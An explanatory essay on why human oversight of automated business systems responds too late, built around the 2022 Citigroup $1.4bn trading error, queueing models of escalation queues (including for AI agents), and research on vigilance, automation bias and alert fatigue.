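# Failures of human oversight in automated business systems: operations teams, escalation queues and response times

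## How an escalation queue works, and one that failed

Human oversight of an automated business system means that people watch software that trades shares, moves payments, connects calls, directs vehicles or runs other software, and step in when something looks wrong. The operations team is the staff who watch the system while it runs and deal with whatever it cannot handle. They usually have little to do to the system itself, and are needed for the unusual cases.

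When such a case comes up, the system or a junior colleague escalates it, which means passing it to someone with more knowledge or authority. Escalated cases wait in an escalation queue, which may be a ticket system, an inbox or a phone line. An auditor can fairly easily check that a company has a queue and that somebody's name is on the rota, but will find it much harder to establish that a person will reach the right case in time to act on it.

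### From alert to action

Suppose a company's payment software starts paying supplier invoices twice. A monitoring rule raises an alert about the unusual total (detection). The ticket system sends the alert to a team (routing), and at some point a person on shift opens it and takes it on (acknowledgement). That person works out what is going wrong (diagnosis), decides to pause the payments rather than let them finish (decision), and pauses them (action). This last step can require finding the right screen or a colleague with the right password.

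Response time runs from the moment someone or something raises the case to the moment a person acts on it. It is a sum:

response time = routing + acknowledgement + diagnosis + decision + action

The intervention window is the time within which acting can still prevent or undo the harm. It opens when the fault occurs, which is usually before anyone knows about it, so the delay in detection has to go into the comparison too:

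detection delay + response time < intervention window

Suppose the bank irrevocably releases the duplicate payments 30 minutes after the fault begins. Detection takes 4 minutes, routing 1, acknowledgement 12, diagnosis 9, the decision 5 and the action 2. The response time, measured from the alert, is 29 minutes, but the action finishes 33 minutes after the fault began, too late to stop the payments. Nobody in this example was slow, and the longest step was the wait for someone to open the case, which queueing formulas can predict from how busy the team is.

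Nuclear safety engineers have worked with this comparison in a more careful form. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely plant operators are to fail at a task with a method described in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). It breaks a human response into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution of the action and coordination between teams, any of which can fail. Separately, it estimates the chance that people do everything right and finish too late. The NRC describes this as the probability that the time an operator requires exceeds the time available before the undesired consequences:

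P = Pr(time required > time available)

The time a team needs to respond and the time it has both vary from case to case, so averages mislead. A team that needs 4 minutes for half its cases and 12 for the other half averages 8 minutes, but with a 10-minute window it misses half its cases.

### Before, during and after

The time people have to intervene depends a good deal on where a company places them in the process. At an approval gate, the system pauses until a person approves its next action, so a slow answer causes delay, and the danger is a hasty or careless approval. With monitoring, the system keeps acting while people watch, so time spent diagnosing a problem leaves less time to stop it. Review afterwards can correct the accounts and change the settings for next time, but it can repair the harm only if it is reversible.

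Financial regulation divides controls in much the same way. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain has kept in its own law, requires controls before an order goes to an exchange, real-time alerts during trading, and further controls on the resulting risks afterwards. Under its chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, software must generate an alert within five seconds of the event, and the staff who receive it must respond "in a timely manner". Firms must also test their emergency contact procedures, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. The chapter on *General Organisational Requirements* requires firms to employ "a sufficient number of staff" with the necessary skills. These articles leave each firm to decide how many staff are sufficient and how many minutes they have to respond.

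### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading company, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, had controls at all of these points on the morning it sold $1.4bn of European shares by mistake. Two British regulators have reconstructed that morning almost minute by minute, in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks.

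It was a public holiday in Britain. A client had asked to sell 24,800 lots of futures on the MSCI World Index, a measure of share prices worldwide. A trader on the bank's Delta 1 desk began selling a basket of European shares to offset part of the risk.

At 08:48 the Algorithmic Service Desk, the operations team that watched the bank's own orders as they executed, handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk because the Service Desk's staff were on scheduled leave. The Electronic Execution desk normally looked after outside clients' orders and did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from internal desks. The FCA says the arrangement was based on "a general understanding" that one desk would stand in for the other.

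At 08:54 the trader typed the order straight into the order management system, PTE, because a spreadsheet tool for building baskets was out of service. The trader intended a $58m sale but entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. PTE built a basket of 58 million units of an index that stood at $7,684.40, containing 349 stocks worth about $444bn.

The trader did check the size, in a field that normally shows the quantity multiplied by the index price. The data feed that supplied the price was down, and the software had substituted a price of minus one, so the field showed –58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader was hoping to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

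At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 from hard blocks, which the user cannot override, and the rest came from soft blocks, which the user can. Reading the whole list meant going through about forty screens, which the software did not require. The most useful warning, from a soft block on baskets worth more than $100m, was at the bottom. Because market data was missing, it gave no total value and instead read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the value of the whole basket).

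The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override. A second, much shorter box then asked for final confirmation and showed the total of what remained, about $196bn, more than three thousand times the intended sale. The trader clicked OK. The cluttered list in the first box can explain why the trader overrode the warnings, but it doesn't explain well why the trader then confirmed the order.

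From there the order passed to CitiSmart, the bank's execution system, which was to sell the shares in small slices over the rest of the day. The FCA's tally shows how much the automatic controls caught on the way:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7bn |
| Began to execute, then suspended automatically | 242 | $163bn |
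| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

Four controls caused the suspensions. One halted sales of a stock if its price had moved 15% since the order began. The Electronic Execution desk had weakened this control in March 2020 by raising the threshold from 5% during the turmoil at the start of the Covid pandemic, and nobody reviewed the threshold afterwards. The control suspended eight orders on 2 May.

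Selling began at 08:56:40. Within six seconds, CitiSmart had produced an information alert for each of the 284 orders, all of which were above the $25m level that called for review. The alerts appeared on a monitoring screen but did not stop any orders. According to the PRA, anyone reading the screen could see that they all came from a single desk and trader. The Electronic Execution desk member who was covering did not escalate them.

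Share prices started to drop about a minute later. The Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday thinned trading* (2022) reports that the STOXX 600, a broad European index, fell over two percentage points in around two minutes from 08:58 London time, and that the main Stockholm index was down 8% at its lowest. Clients began asking the Electronic Execution desk what was happening. The desk called the bank's trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause, while the 284 alerts were in its own monitoring system.

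At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report for an unrelated reason, to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The report should have shown that the bank had a $1.075bn exposure to a rise in shares. Instead it showed an $800m position the other way, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

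The bank had one more team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, whose job included looking for signs of disorderly markets. Its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. At 09:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation, the team escalated the matter by email to the Electronic Execution desk. It got no reply and followed up four hours later. By then the desk did not need the email, because after the trader cancelled, a senior manager had told it about the bank's part in the fall.

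The error cost Citigroup $48m in trading losses. In May 2024 the FCA fined the London company £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The German regulator, BaFin, also fined the bank's German subsidiary €12,975,000 (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The subsidiary had outsourced its monitoring of algorithmic trading to London, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024), but BaFin still held it responsible.

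### How long the bank had

A Citigroup spokesperson, quoted in The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error*, described the incident as an individual error "identified and corrected within minutes". This is accurate, but whether that was fast enough depends on which harm is being considered.

The algorithm was pacing itself over a whole day. When the trader cancelled, 13 minutes and 50 seconds after the first sales, less than 1% of the $189bn in CitiSmart had gone. Measured against the sale of the entire basket, the cancellation came early. Measured against the fall in share prices, it came far too late, because that began some 80 seconds in and was largely over within a few minutes. (Both regulators write only that the fall "coincided" with the orders. The law firm Linklaters, in Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*,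 treats the orders as its cause, and given the timing and the thin holiday trading that seems the natural reading.)

Roughly ten of the nearly fourteen minutes passed before the trader noticed anything, and diagnosing the problem and cancelling took the remaining three and a half. The PRA argues that if the desk had escalated the 284 alerts, the trader could have cancelled the trade immediately. The FCA says only that escalation might have led to an earlier cancellation and a smaller loss. The timeline better supports the FCA's version. If somebody had phoned the trader the instant the last alert appeared, and diagnosis and cancelling had still taken three and a half minutes, the cancellation would have come at about 09:00, when prices were already falling. A trader who had been told what to look for might have been quicker. Still, escalation would probably have reduced the loss but not prevented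 the market drop.

In two earlier incidents at the same company, both described in the PRA's notice, the response failed at other steps. In May 2018 a client's trade needed a purchase and a matching sale of the same stock in an exchange's closing auction. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The Electronic Execution desk was working through its alerts in sequence because its monitoring system did not rank them by size or urgency, or link related orders. The desk resubmitted part of the purchase, but the auction reached its fixed closing time before anyone saw the alert about the sale, which was further down the queue. The incident cost $2.7m.

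In May 2021 a software fault at Citigroup sent orders to an exchange at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27. Citigroup's technical support staff sought approval from the Electronic Execution desk and cancelled the parent order by hand. By the time they finished, at 14:45, 1,066,493 orders had been sent, which at that rate would have taken about half an hour. The bank's own monitoring had not detected the problem because the same fault had disabled the control that would have raised an alert.

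### Competing explanations

The events of 2 May fit several accounts of why people intervene late, and each has something in the record to support it.

One explanation is that operations teams have too few people for the cases that arrive. The FCA found that Citigroup's Algorithmic Service Desk was understaffed and had carried a vacancy for a year despite efforts to fill it, and that its stand-ins were busy with client calls on the day of the incident. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten trading firms, also found that some had only a small number of staff to investigate a large volume of market-abuse alerts.

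A second explanation is that people who see many mostly unimportant warnings stop taking them in, however much time they have. Eighteen months before the big error, another Delta 1 trade had gone wrong after a trader closed a warning in the same kind of pop-up. The trader indicated that the warning came up frequently because of data problems. Linklaters suggests that the screen's design may have got people into the habit of clicking through it.

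According to a third account, the weakness is managers who install controls and then let staff ignore them. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate, and warned that erroneous orders might reach the market as a result.

Unclear authority may be another cause. People hesitate when they are unsure whether a problem is theirs or whether they may halt it without asking. Such doubt could easily arise on a desk that did not usually watch these orders and had an informal understanding about who covered whom. The FCA's 2025 review also found firms that had not clearly defined or documented who owned their trading controls.

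The last explanation is that the bank should never have needed a person to step in, because an automatic limit could have rejected the whole basket at 08:56. Citigroup's Delta 1 desk in New York had traded under such a hard block since May 2013, and the limit was $4bn by the time of the error. London got the same limit on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the trade.

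## The case that teams lack capacity

A team can intervene late even when everyone on it is careful, alert and sure of their authority. How soon they can act on a case depends on how many cases arrive and how many people are available to review them. A company that staffs for the average load to avoid paying idle reviewers has little spare capacity. When something breaks and the number of cases surges, the wait is longest just when a quick response matters most. On this view, delays result mostly from caseload and staffing, and better training or stricter instructions will do little to reduce them.

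The arithmetic comes from queueing theory, which grew out of Agner Krarup Erlang's studies of calls at the Copenhagen telephone exchange.

### How a busy team becomes a slow one

The arrival rate, written λ, is the number of cases that arrive per hour. The service time is how long one person spends on a case after opening it, which covers diagnosis, decision and action. Someone who averages ten minutes a case has a service rate, μ, of six cases an hour, and c such people can together handle cμ. Utilisation is the share of that capacity taken up by arriving work:

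ρ = λ / (cμ)

While ρ is above 1, the backlog grows. When ρ is below 1, the team keeps up on average, but cases still wait because they arrive at irregular intervals.

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the backlog to the wait:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of cases waiting and W is the average wait. If 30 cases arrive an hour and 90 are waiting on average, the average wait is three hours. The law holds for long-run averages regardless of the pattern of arrivals or the order in which people take the cases, so it can be used to check a company's figures. If a manager reports 30 arrivals an hour, 90 cases waiting and a five-minute average wait, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

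Little's law cannot predict the wait from the number of staff. For that, planners use the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that an arriving case finds every reviewer busy. Writing a for λ/μ, the average number of reviewers at work:

P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × 1/(1−ρ)

mean wait = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

Take six reviewers who average ten minutes a case, so that the team can handle 36 an hour. At 27 arrivals an hour, a is 4.5 and ρ is 0.75. X comes to 46.1 and the other terms add up to 63.3, so the chance of having to wait is 46.1/109.4, or 42%. The team's spare capacity is 9 cases an hour, and 0.42 divided by 9 is 0.047 hours, a little under three minutes. The same calculation for busier teams gives:

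| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait | Mean number waiting | Share waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 75% | 42% | 2.8 min | 1.3 | 9% |
| 30 | 83% | 59% | 5.9 min | 2.9 | 22% |
| 33 | 92% | 78% | 15.6 min | 8.6 | 47% |
| 35 | 97% | 92% | 55.5 min | 32.3 | 78% |

Arrivals rise by 30% from the top row to the bottom, and the mean wait rises almost twentyfold because the formula divides by spare capacity, which shrinks from nine cases an hour to one. Reviewers can't save idle time for later, so they have only this spare capacity to catch up with after a cluster of cases. For the same reason, a seventh reviewer would cut the mean wait at 35 cases an hour from 55 minutes to less than five, which is the capacity explanation's best argument for hiring.

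### One bad hour

Suppose the same team normally gets 27 cases an hour, and a fault sends it 72 in one hour. The reviewers clear 36, so the backlog grows by 36. When arrivals drop back to 27, the team reduces the backlog by nine cases an hour and clears it in four hours. If arrivals settled at 33 instead, clearing it would take twelve hours.

This backlog is hard to see in the day's average load. Twenty-three hours at 27 cases and one at 72 average 28.9 cases an hour, or 80% utilisation, for which Erlang C predicts a mean wait of about four and a half minutes. But 180 of the day's 693 cases arrive while the backlog exists. They wait roughly half an hour each, and those that arrive at the end of the surge wait about an hour. The true daily mean is around ten minutes, which still understates these waits because it includes hundreds of cases that hardly waited. The cases in the surge are also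 the most likely to concern the fault.

A manager could object that most escalated cases are not urgent, and that reviewers can take the few urgent ones first. If 5 of the 35 cases an hour are urgent and reviewers always take those next, the urgent ones wait under two minutes on average, while the rest wait about 64 minutes instead of 55. But this requires a person or system to identify the urgent cases before a reviewer opens them. In May 2018, four years before the $1.4bn error, a Citigroup desk missed a closing auction while working through a list of unranked alerts.

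### When faster work makes a longer queue

Erlang C assumes a particular spread of handling times, with many short cases and a few long ones. For a single reviewer, or a team treated as one, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula allows any spread:

mean wait = ρ/(1−ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × mean service time

The term v measures how much service times vary. It is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean, so it is zero if every case takes equally long. Variability lengthens queues because a case arriving at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one.

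Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the formula to show how an AI tool can save time on the average task and still make other tasks wait longer. In their model, the tool drafts a piece of work with almost no human time. A reviewer checks the draft but misses some errors, which come back later as rework for the same team. Total human time on a task is therefore the review time plus any rework time.

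In their illustration, people take an hour per task by hand, with little variation (v = 0.10). With the tool, each draft takes half an hour to check, and 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses. Since the mean over all tasks is 51 minutes, each missed error must take about two hours and twenty minutes to repair. The tool reduces the average time by nine minutes but raises v to 1.25.

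With those numbers, the formula for a team that can do one hour of work per hour gives a wait of 33 minutes under manual handling and 42 minutes with the tool if one task arrives every two hours. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is almost five hours by hand and just over three with the tool, because a team so close to its limit gains more from the lower average time per task than it loses from the variation. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour.

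These figures count only the time before someone starts on a task. When the work itself is included, the tool in this example is slower only between roughly 0.5 and 0.67 tasks an hour, and then by little more than a minute. Someone waiting for an ordinary task to be finished would hardly notice. The delay can matter more for an urgent escalation handled by the same team that handles the drafts, because the tool doesn't speed up work on the escalation, which may have to wait for a two-hour repair on another task.

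The numbers are also assumptions chosen to show the mechanism. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the variability under AI is the hardest quantity to measure, because rare and costly failures cause most of it. To measure it, a company would have to follow finished tasks long enough to see which ones came back.

Rework also affects whether AI can relieve an overloaded team. Bartolucci and Vivo show that it can, but only if checking plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand, and only if enough of the work goes through the tool. With their illustrative times, a team that receives 1.1 hours of manual work per hour has to send at least 61% of its tasks through AI before the queue stops growing. A company that pushes the repairs onto customers or another department will think it has met these conditions when it has only moved the work.

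### Why a busy team checks less

A long queue also changes how much checking is worth doing. An extra minute on one draft is an extra minute for everything behind it, so reviewer time becomes more expensive as the queue grows. Bartolucci and Vivo work out which drafts a reviewer should examine if the aim is to keep the combined cost of errors and delay as low as possible. The reviewer should check a draft only if the chance that it contains an error exceeds

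π* = θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of the delay that another hour of review causes, κ is how quickly reviewing finds errors and K is the loss if one escapes. Congestion raises θ, so more drafts go through unread and those that do get a check get a shorter one.

In their numerical example, the mix of drafts becomes riskier while the number arriving stays the same. The riskier drafts need more checking and cause more rework, so utilisation rises from 50% to 62%, and the threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers who had been checking anything with a one-in-nine chance of being wrong now wave through drafts with a chance of nearly one in three. A different price on errors would move the threshold a good deal, but the direction follows from the formula. Nobody in the model is tired or complacent. (People do tire, and they stop noticing, but that is a separate explanation.)

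Software that decides what to escalate faces the same trade-off. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that gives each case a risk score and either handles it automatically or sends it to a team of experts. The lowest-cost policy escalates a case only when the expected cost of an automated mistake exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of delaying the other cases in the queue. The cost of delay rises as the backlog grows, so the system should handle riskier cases automatically. A short escalation queue is therefore weak evidence of good oversight, because the software may have stopped sending the team cases it would have sent on a quieter day.

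Wang and Rachev also find a limit beyond which no escalation policy works. A company may decide that some cases are too risky ever to automate, and the number of these may rise when its algorithm becomes less reliable, as a fraud model does when fraudsters change their methods. If the long-run average of these compulsory reviews exceeds the team's capacity, the company must either let the queue keep growing or break its own safety rule. For example, the same team of six might face 27 compulsory reviews an hour in normal periods and 60 in bad ones. If bad periods make up 20% of the time, the average is 33.6 an hour, which the team can handle in the long run. If they make up 30%, the average is 36.9, which exceeds the team's capacity.

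Coping in the long run is a weak standard, though. Even in the version that counts as stable, the queue grows by 24 cases an hour while the algorithm is malfunctioning, when people most need to see the cases quickly.

### When the wait is longer than the window

Queueing formulas estimate how long a request will wait, but judging whether the response is late also requires a deadline. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compares the two for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, such as a purchasing system. SARC is a scheme for building legal and company rules into the software that runs the agent. Some of the rules require the agent to stop and escalate to a person. Each of these must state a reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without adding to its cost.

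Besanson treats the people who answer as an Erlang C queue. If the expected wait is longer than the reversibility window, the escalation is "structurally too slow": on average the answer will come too late, however conscientious the person who gives it. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Besanson argues that a company can therefore measure whether its oversight is effective, and should not simply assert it. The company has four options if the wait is too long:

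- add reviewers
- tighten the rule that triggers escalation
- block that kind of action outright
- refuse the action by default when nobody answers in time

Adding reviewers can work very well near full capacity, as it did with the seventh reviewer. Tightening the escalation rule is less straightforward. Besanson explains it as escalating earlier, which gives people more time, but also points out that a stricter rule sends them more cases, and near full capacity a few more cases lengthen the wait sharply. The change helps only if escalating earlier gains more minutes than the longer queue loses. A company could instead narrow the rule so that fewer cases qualify, but that means deciding that some cases don't need a person.

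Blocking and refusing by default both remove the need for a quick answer. SARC requires refusal whenever no reviewer can respond within the window, on the grounds that letting the action proceed would switch off human oversight whenever the team was busy. The drawback is that legitimate work stops during a surge. Refusal also suits an approval gate much better than monitoring, where only halting the system will help.

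Comparing the average wait with the window is too lenient a test, for two reasons. First, the average can be within the window even when many cases miss it. At 33 cases an hour, cases wait an average of 16 minutes for one of the six reviewers, well within a 20-minute window, but 29% wait longer than 20 minutes. Second, the wait is only part of the response time. In one of Besanson's examples, the software holds a purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes and then refuses it. If the six reviewers handled 27 such orders an hour, the mean wait would be under three minutes, which would easily pass the test. But the reviewers also need an average of ten minutes to deal with each order, and on Erlang C's assumptions about half the orders would still have no answer when the time ran out.

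Another way to shorten the queue is to send it less work. An agent that takes the rules into account when planning will attempt fewer actions that need approval, and Besanson suggests that this can help an overloaded team more than extra staff would. Halving the 35 cases an hour would cut the mean wait from 55 minutes to about 17 seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends managing the flow more directly. A company should set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and when the load exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing the agents is a sensible addition to Besanson's four options because it is the only one that neither requires extra staff nor refuses anything, though it gives up some of the speed for which the company bought the agents.

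### Limiting how much people review

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce experts and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was any good. It says companies then deploy systems without adequate checking, and hidden risks accumulate. Herbold's *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams whose developers must spend time monitoring each supervised agent and resolving what the agents escalate. The developers' hours therefore limit how many supervised agents a team can run, and leaving some agent places unfilled can cost less than filling them all.

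One answer is to fix the amount of reviewing in advance. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work and AI makes submitting easy. An institution would cap the time its reviewers spend in each period, say at 100 hours a week, based on its own records of the workload at which errors begin to rise. Unfinished work would carry over to the next period. Reviewers would then not have to rush, which gives them a chance to review properly.

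Capping reviewers' workload doesn't make cases move faster. Naito proves that the cap limits the reviewers' load however much work arrives, but limits the backlog only if the institution also restricts how much work it admits. If 120 hours of work enter the queue each week and reviewers do 100, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week and reaches 200 hours after ten weeks. By Little's law, a new case then waits about two weeks. That may be tolerable for a patent application, but an escalated payment would have gone through long before anyone reviewed it.

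Restricting admissions keeps the queue short, but in a business system the cases left out have to wait elsewhere, be refused or go ahead without review. Naito shows that if demand grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity doesn't, the share of cases admitted has to keep shrinking. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The argument about growth assumes that outsiders are free to send in ever more work. An operations team whose own company controls the systems that generate its cases can, at least in principle, limit that growth.

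### Where the formulas break down

Erlang C and Pollaczek–Khinchine both assume that cases arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), but alerts often don't arrive this way. If cases average 27 an hour, the chance of 72 or more in a given hour is less than one in a trillion under this assumption. Yet a single fault can produce that many in seconds, as when Citigroup's execution system generated 284 alerts in six seconds.

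Call centres are the best-studied example of the problem. *Workload forecasting for a call center* (2010) points to evidence that the rate of calls changes over the day, which planners can handle by calculating each hour separately. Arrivals also vary more than a Poisson process allows, even around a good forecast, and this is harder to handle. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) warns that ignoring this extra variation makes estimates of performance too optimistic. The problem particularly affects the square-root rule, a common way to set staffing, which adds to the average workload a safety margin proportional to its square root. The rule gives large teams a proportionally thin margin, which is too small if arrivals are burstier than assumed. Arrivals in successive periods can also depend on each other, and *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard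 arrival processes* (2020) notes that researchers have paid this relatively little attention.

John Kingman's approximation accounts for irregular arrivals by replacing the 1 in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula with a measure of how irregular they are. When arrivals are burstier, waits are longer at the same utilisation, so the simple formulas understate the capacity problem.

They also assume that any reviewer can take any case. If each case had to go to one particular person, because only that person knew the system or could approve the action, the six reviewers would work as six separate queues. At 27 cases an hour, the mean wait would be 30 minutes instead of three. The wait depends on the capacity of the few people who can settle the case, and headcount can be a poor guide to that.

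Other departures from the formulas' assumptions make them overstate delays. The 55-minute wait at 35 cases an hour is a long-run average that takes days of steady arrivals to build up, so a team that starts each morning with an empty queue will have shorter waits, though one that runs round the clock may not. Related alerts may also need only one decision. At ten minutes each, Citigroup's 284 alerts would have kept six reviewers busy for almost eight hours, but they all came from one trader's order, so a person who noticed that had only one case to handle.

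The most important assumption for oversight is that the quality of a review doesn't depend on the length of the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo drop this assumption and find that reviews become less thorough as the workload rises. Naito cites some evidence for this from patent offices. When a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. If operations teams react in the same way, they will hurry, and their queues will be shorter than Erlang C predicts. A company that measures only response times will then see that the team is fast but not that it is overloaded.

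## The case that reviewers stop noticing

Queueing theory can predict when a reviewer will open a case, but not whether the reviewer will notice what is wrong with it. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events, and failures become rarer as a system becomes more reliable. In the strong form of the argument, hiring more reviewers cannot fix this, because each new reviewer watches the same system, finds nothing wrong most of the time and gradually stops looking hard.

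In *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, an opinion piece about staff who supervise AI, Bhasker (2026) argues that people cannot supervise autonomous systems for long without their attention degrading, and that companies call on them for the most ambiguous and risky decisions, where a lapse does the most harm. The piece contains no data. The evidence comes from research on three different problems: people miss more the longer they watch, they trust a system that is usually right, and they stop taking in alerts that are usually wrong.

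### Watching for rare events

Radar operators in the Second World War performed worse the longer they watched. From 1948, Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of this problem. In his best-known task, people watched a pointer step round a clock face for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. Its size and timing depend on the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a 15% fall in detections within 30 minutes of monotonous work. On some tasks the decline begins after only five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, a study of heart activity and attention.

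Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could reduce or eliminate it, as could telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Why people miss more is harder to establish. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to the problem in the early 1960s, separates two causes. Observers may get worse at telling a real event from background noise, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. The theory measures the ability to tell them apart by d′, the distance between the average strength of real events and that of noise, in standard deviations. The observer reports anything stronger than a certain level, called the criterion. If d′ is 2 and the criterion starts halfway between the two averages,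 the theory gives:

| Observer | Real events reported | Noise reported as real |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh (d′ = 2, criterion at 1) | 84% | 16% |
| More cautious (d′ = 2, criterion at 2) | 50% | 2% |
| Less able to tell them apart (d′ = 1, criterion at 1) | 50% | 16% |

Detections fall to 50% whether a reviewer has become too cautious about raising problems or can no longer tell the cases apart, and only the false reports show which has happened. Feedback or different incentives might help the first reviewer, while the second probably needs a rest.

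Studies often find that, over time, observers become more cautious about reporting events. Researchers still dispute whether observers also get worse at telling events apart. This is partly because people in these experiments make so few false reports that the number can hardly fall, so extra caution looks like a loss of ability. Klein and Feltmate describe a 2016 experiment in which Thomson, Besner and Smilek avoided this problem by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals and including words for other animals as decoys. When only the targets and decoys were counted, observers grew more cautious but no worse at telling the two apart. Other researchers have found signs that people stop responding for short periods. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case.

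One explanation for the extra caution is probability matching. Observers seem to start out expecting more real events than there are, then cut back their reports until they roughly match the number of real events. Klein and Feltmate cite a reanalysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea.

These laboratory tasks are all much simpler than the work of an operations team. Team members deal with phone calls, colleagues and several screens, and software raises alerts so that they don't have to spot a flicker on a dial. The results apply best to someone watching a dashboard for trouble that no rule has flagged.

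### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Suppose software approves refunds and gets 199 out of 200 right. An employee who spends five minutes checking each decision will find a mistake about once in every 17 hours of checking. Other work is waiting, and effort spent there produces visible results, so the employee starts to check faster and later glances only at the amounts. This does no harm while the software is right, but when it makes a mistake, the employee approves it.

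Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental research and concluded that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated task, appears when people also have manual tasks that compete for their attention. Automation bias produces errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow the system's incorrect advice.

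Much of the review supports the pessimists. Experts show both complacency and automation bias, as beginners do. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, so adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. But competing tasks play a role in complacency. If it depends on reviewers having too much else to do, a company that hires enough staff to relieve them of their other work should see less of it.

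### What 500 false alerts teach a reviewer

Alerts usually cause the opposite problem, which is that people trust them too little. The reason is mostly arithmetic.

Take a system that handles 10,000 events in a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, which is about 500. The team receives about 509 alerts, of which 9 are real. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

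share of alerts that are real = hs / (hs + f(1 − h))

If 0.1% of events are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless events, then only 1.8% of its alerts, or about one in 57, are for harmful events.

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 events are harmful. If a detector correctly handles 95% of harmless events and 90% of harmful ones, about 98% of its alerts will still be false. Catching all ten harmful events would raise the share of real alerts to just under 2%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only 0.09% of harmless events instead of 5%.

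A reviewer who works through these alerts learns that dismissing one is nearly always right. About one in six runs of 100 alerts contains no real case. Hiring more reviewers does not change the proportion of alerts that are real, and each reviewer sees fewer real cases. With thirty reviewers, each would get only 17 alerts a day, but about three-quarters of the reviewers would see no real case that day.

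Probability matching would make reviewers miss even more real alerts. Suppose they can tell real alerts from false ones as well as the fresh observer in the table above. With the criterion at the halfway point, they would escalate seven or eight of the nine real alerts, along with about 79 false ones. If they cut back to nine escalations a day, only three or four of those would be real, and they would dismiss the other five or six real alerts. They would be as skilled as before, but whoever received the escalations would probably think they had improved, because far fewer of the escalations would be false.

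Real attacks can be much rarer among the alerts that reach security operations centres, whose staff watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one centre logged over four years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that only about 0.01% of that centre's daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack.

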